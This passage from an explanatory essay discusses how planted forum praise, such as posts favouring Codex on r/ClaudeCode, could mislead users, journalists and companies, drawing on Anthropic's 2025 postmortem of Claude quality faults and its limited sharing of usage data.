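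The claim that companies rely mainly on private data is therefore mostly right about decisions but less so about discovering problems. Users noticed both sets of Claude faults before the company confirmed them, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted missing the 2025 faults for too long. The condensed postmortem quotes Anthropic as saying it needs "continuous signal from users" alongside its tests. Planted praise could delay such a discovery by making complaints look like a minority view. Anthropic attributes its delays to other causes, including insensitive tests, privacy limits and bugs whose symptoms differed between systems. Planted posts could plausibly harm companies' decisions, but neither company's account documents such harm.

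People outside the companies have much less evidence to check forum posts against. In the first week of September 2025, a programmer reading r/ClaudeCode could have explained the praise for Codex in at least three ways: Codex had improved, Claude had a fault, or someone was planting posts. Anthropic could examine its servers and OpenAI could look at its growth, but the programmer had to wait for one of them to publish something. Anthropic confirmed two faults in Claude on 8 September and explained those and a third on 17 September. By then, many people had probably chosen a tool.

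Planted praise can also mislead journalists, researchers and buyers who use forum opinion to compare products. Companies share some private data, but they set the terms. Anthropic Insights, for example, sorts Claude conversations into categories and counts them without revealing the conversations. Outside researchers have used its results under agreements that let Anthropic review their publications for private, confidential or dangerous information. These counts can show what people do with Claude, but not whether a thread praising Codex is genuine.

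AI companies also lack internal data about their rivals. OpenAI knows how many people use Codex but not how many Claude Code subscribers are about to leave, and Anthropic lacks the same kind of data about Codex users. Both can learn about each other's customers from forums, where planted praise and criticism are hardest for them to check.
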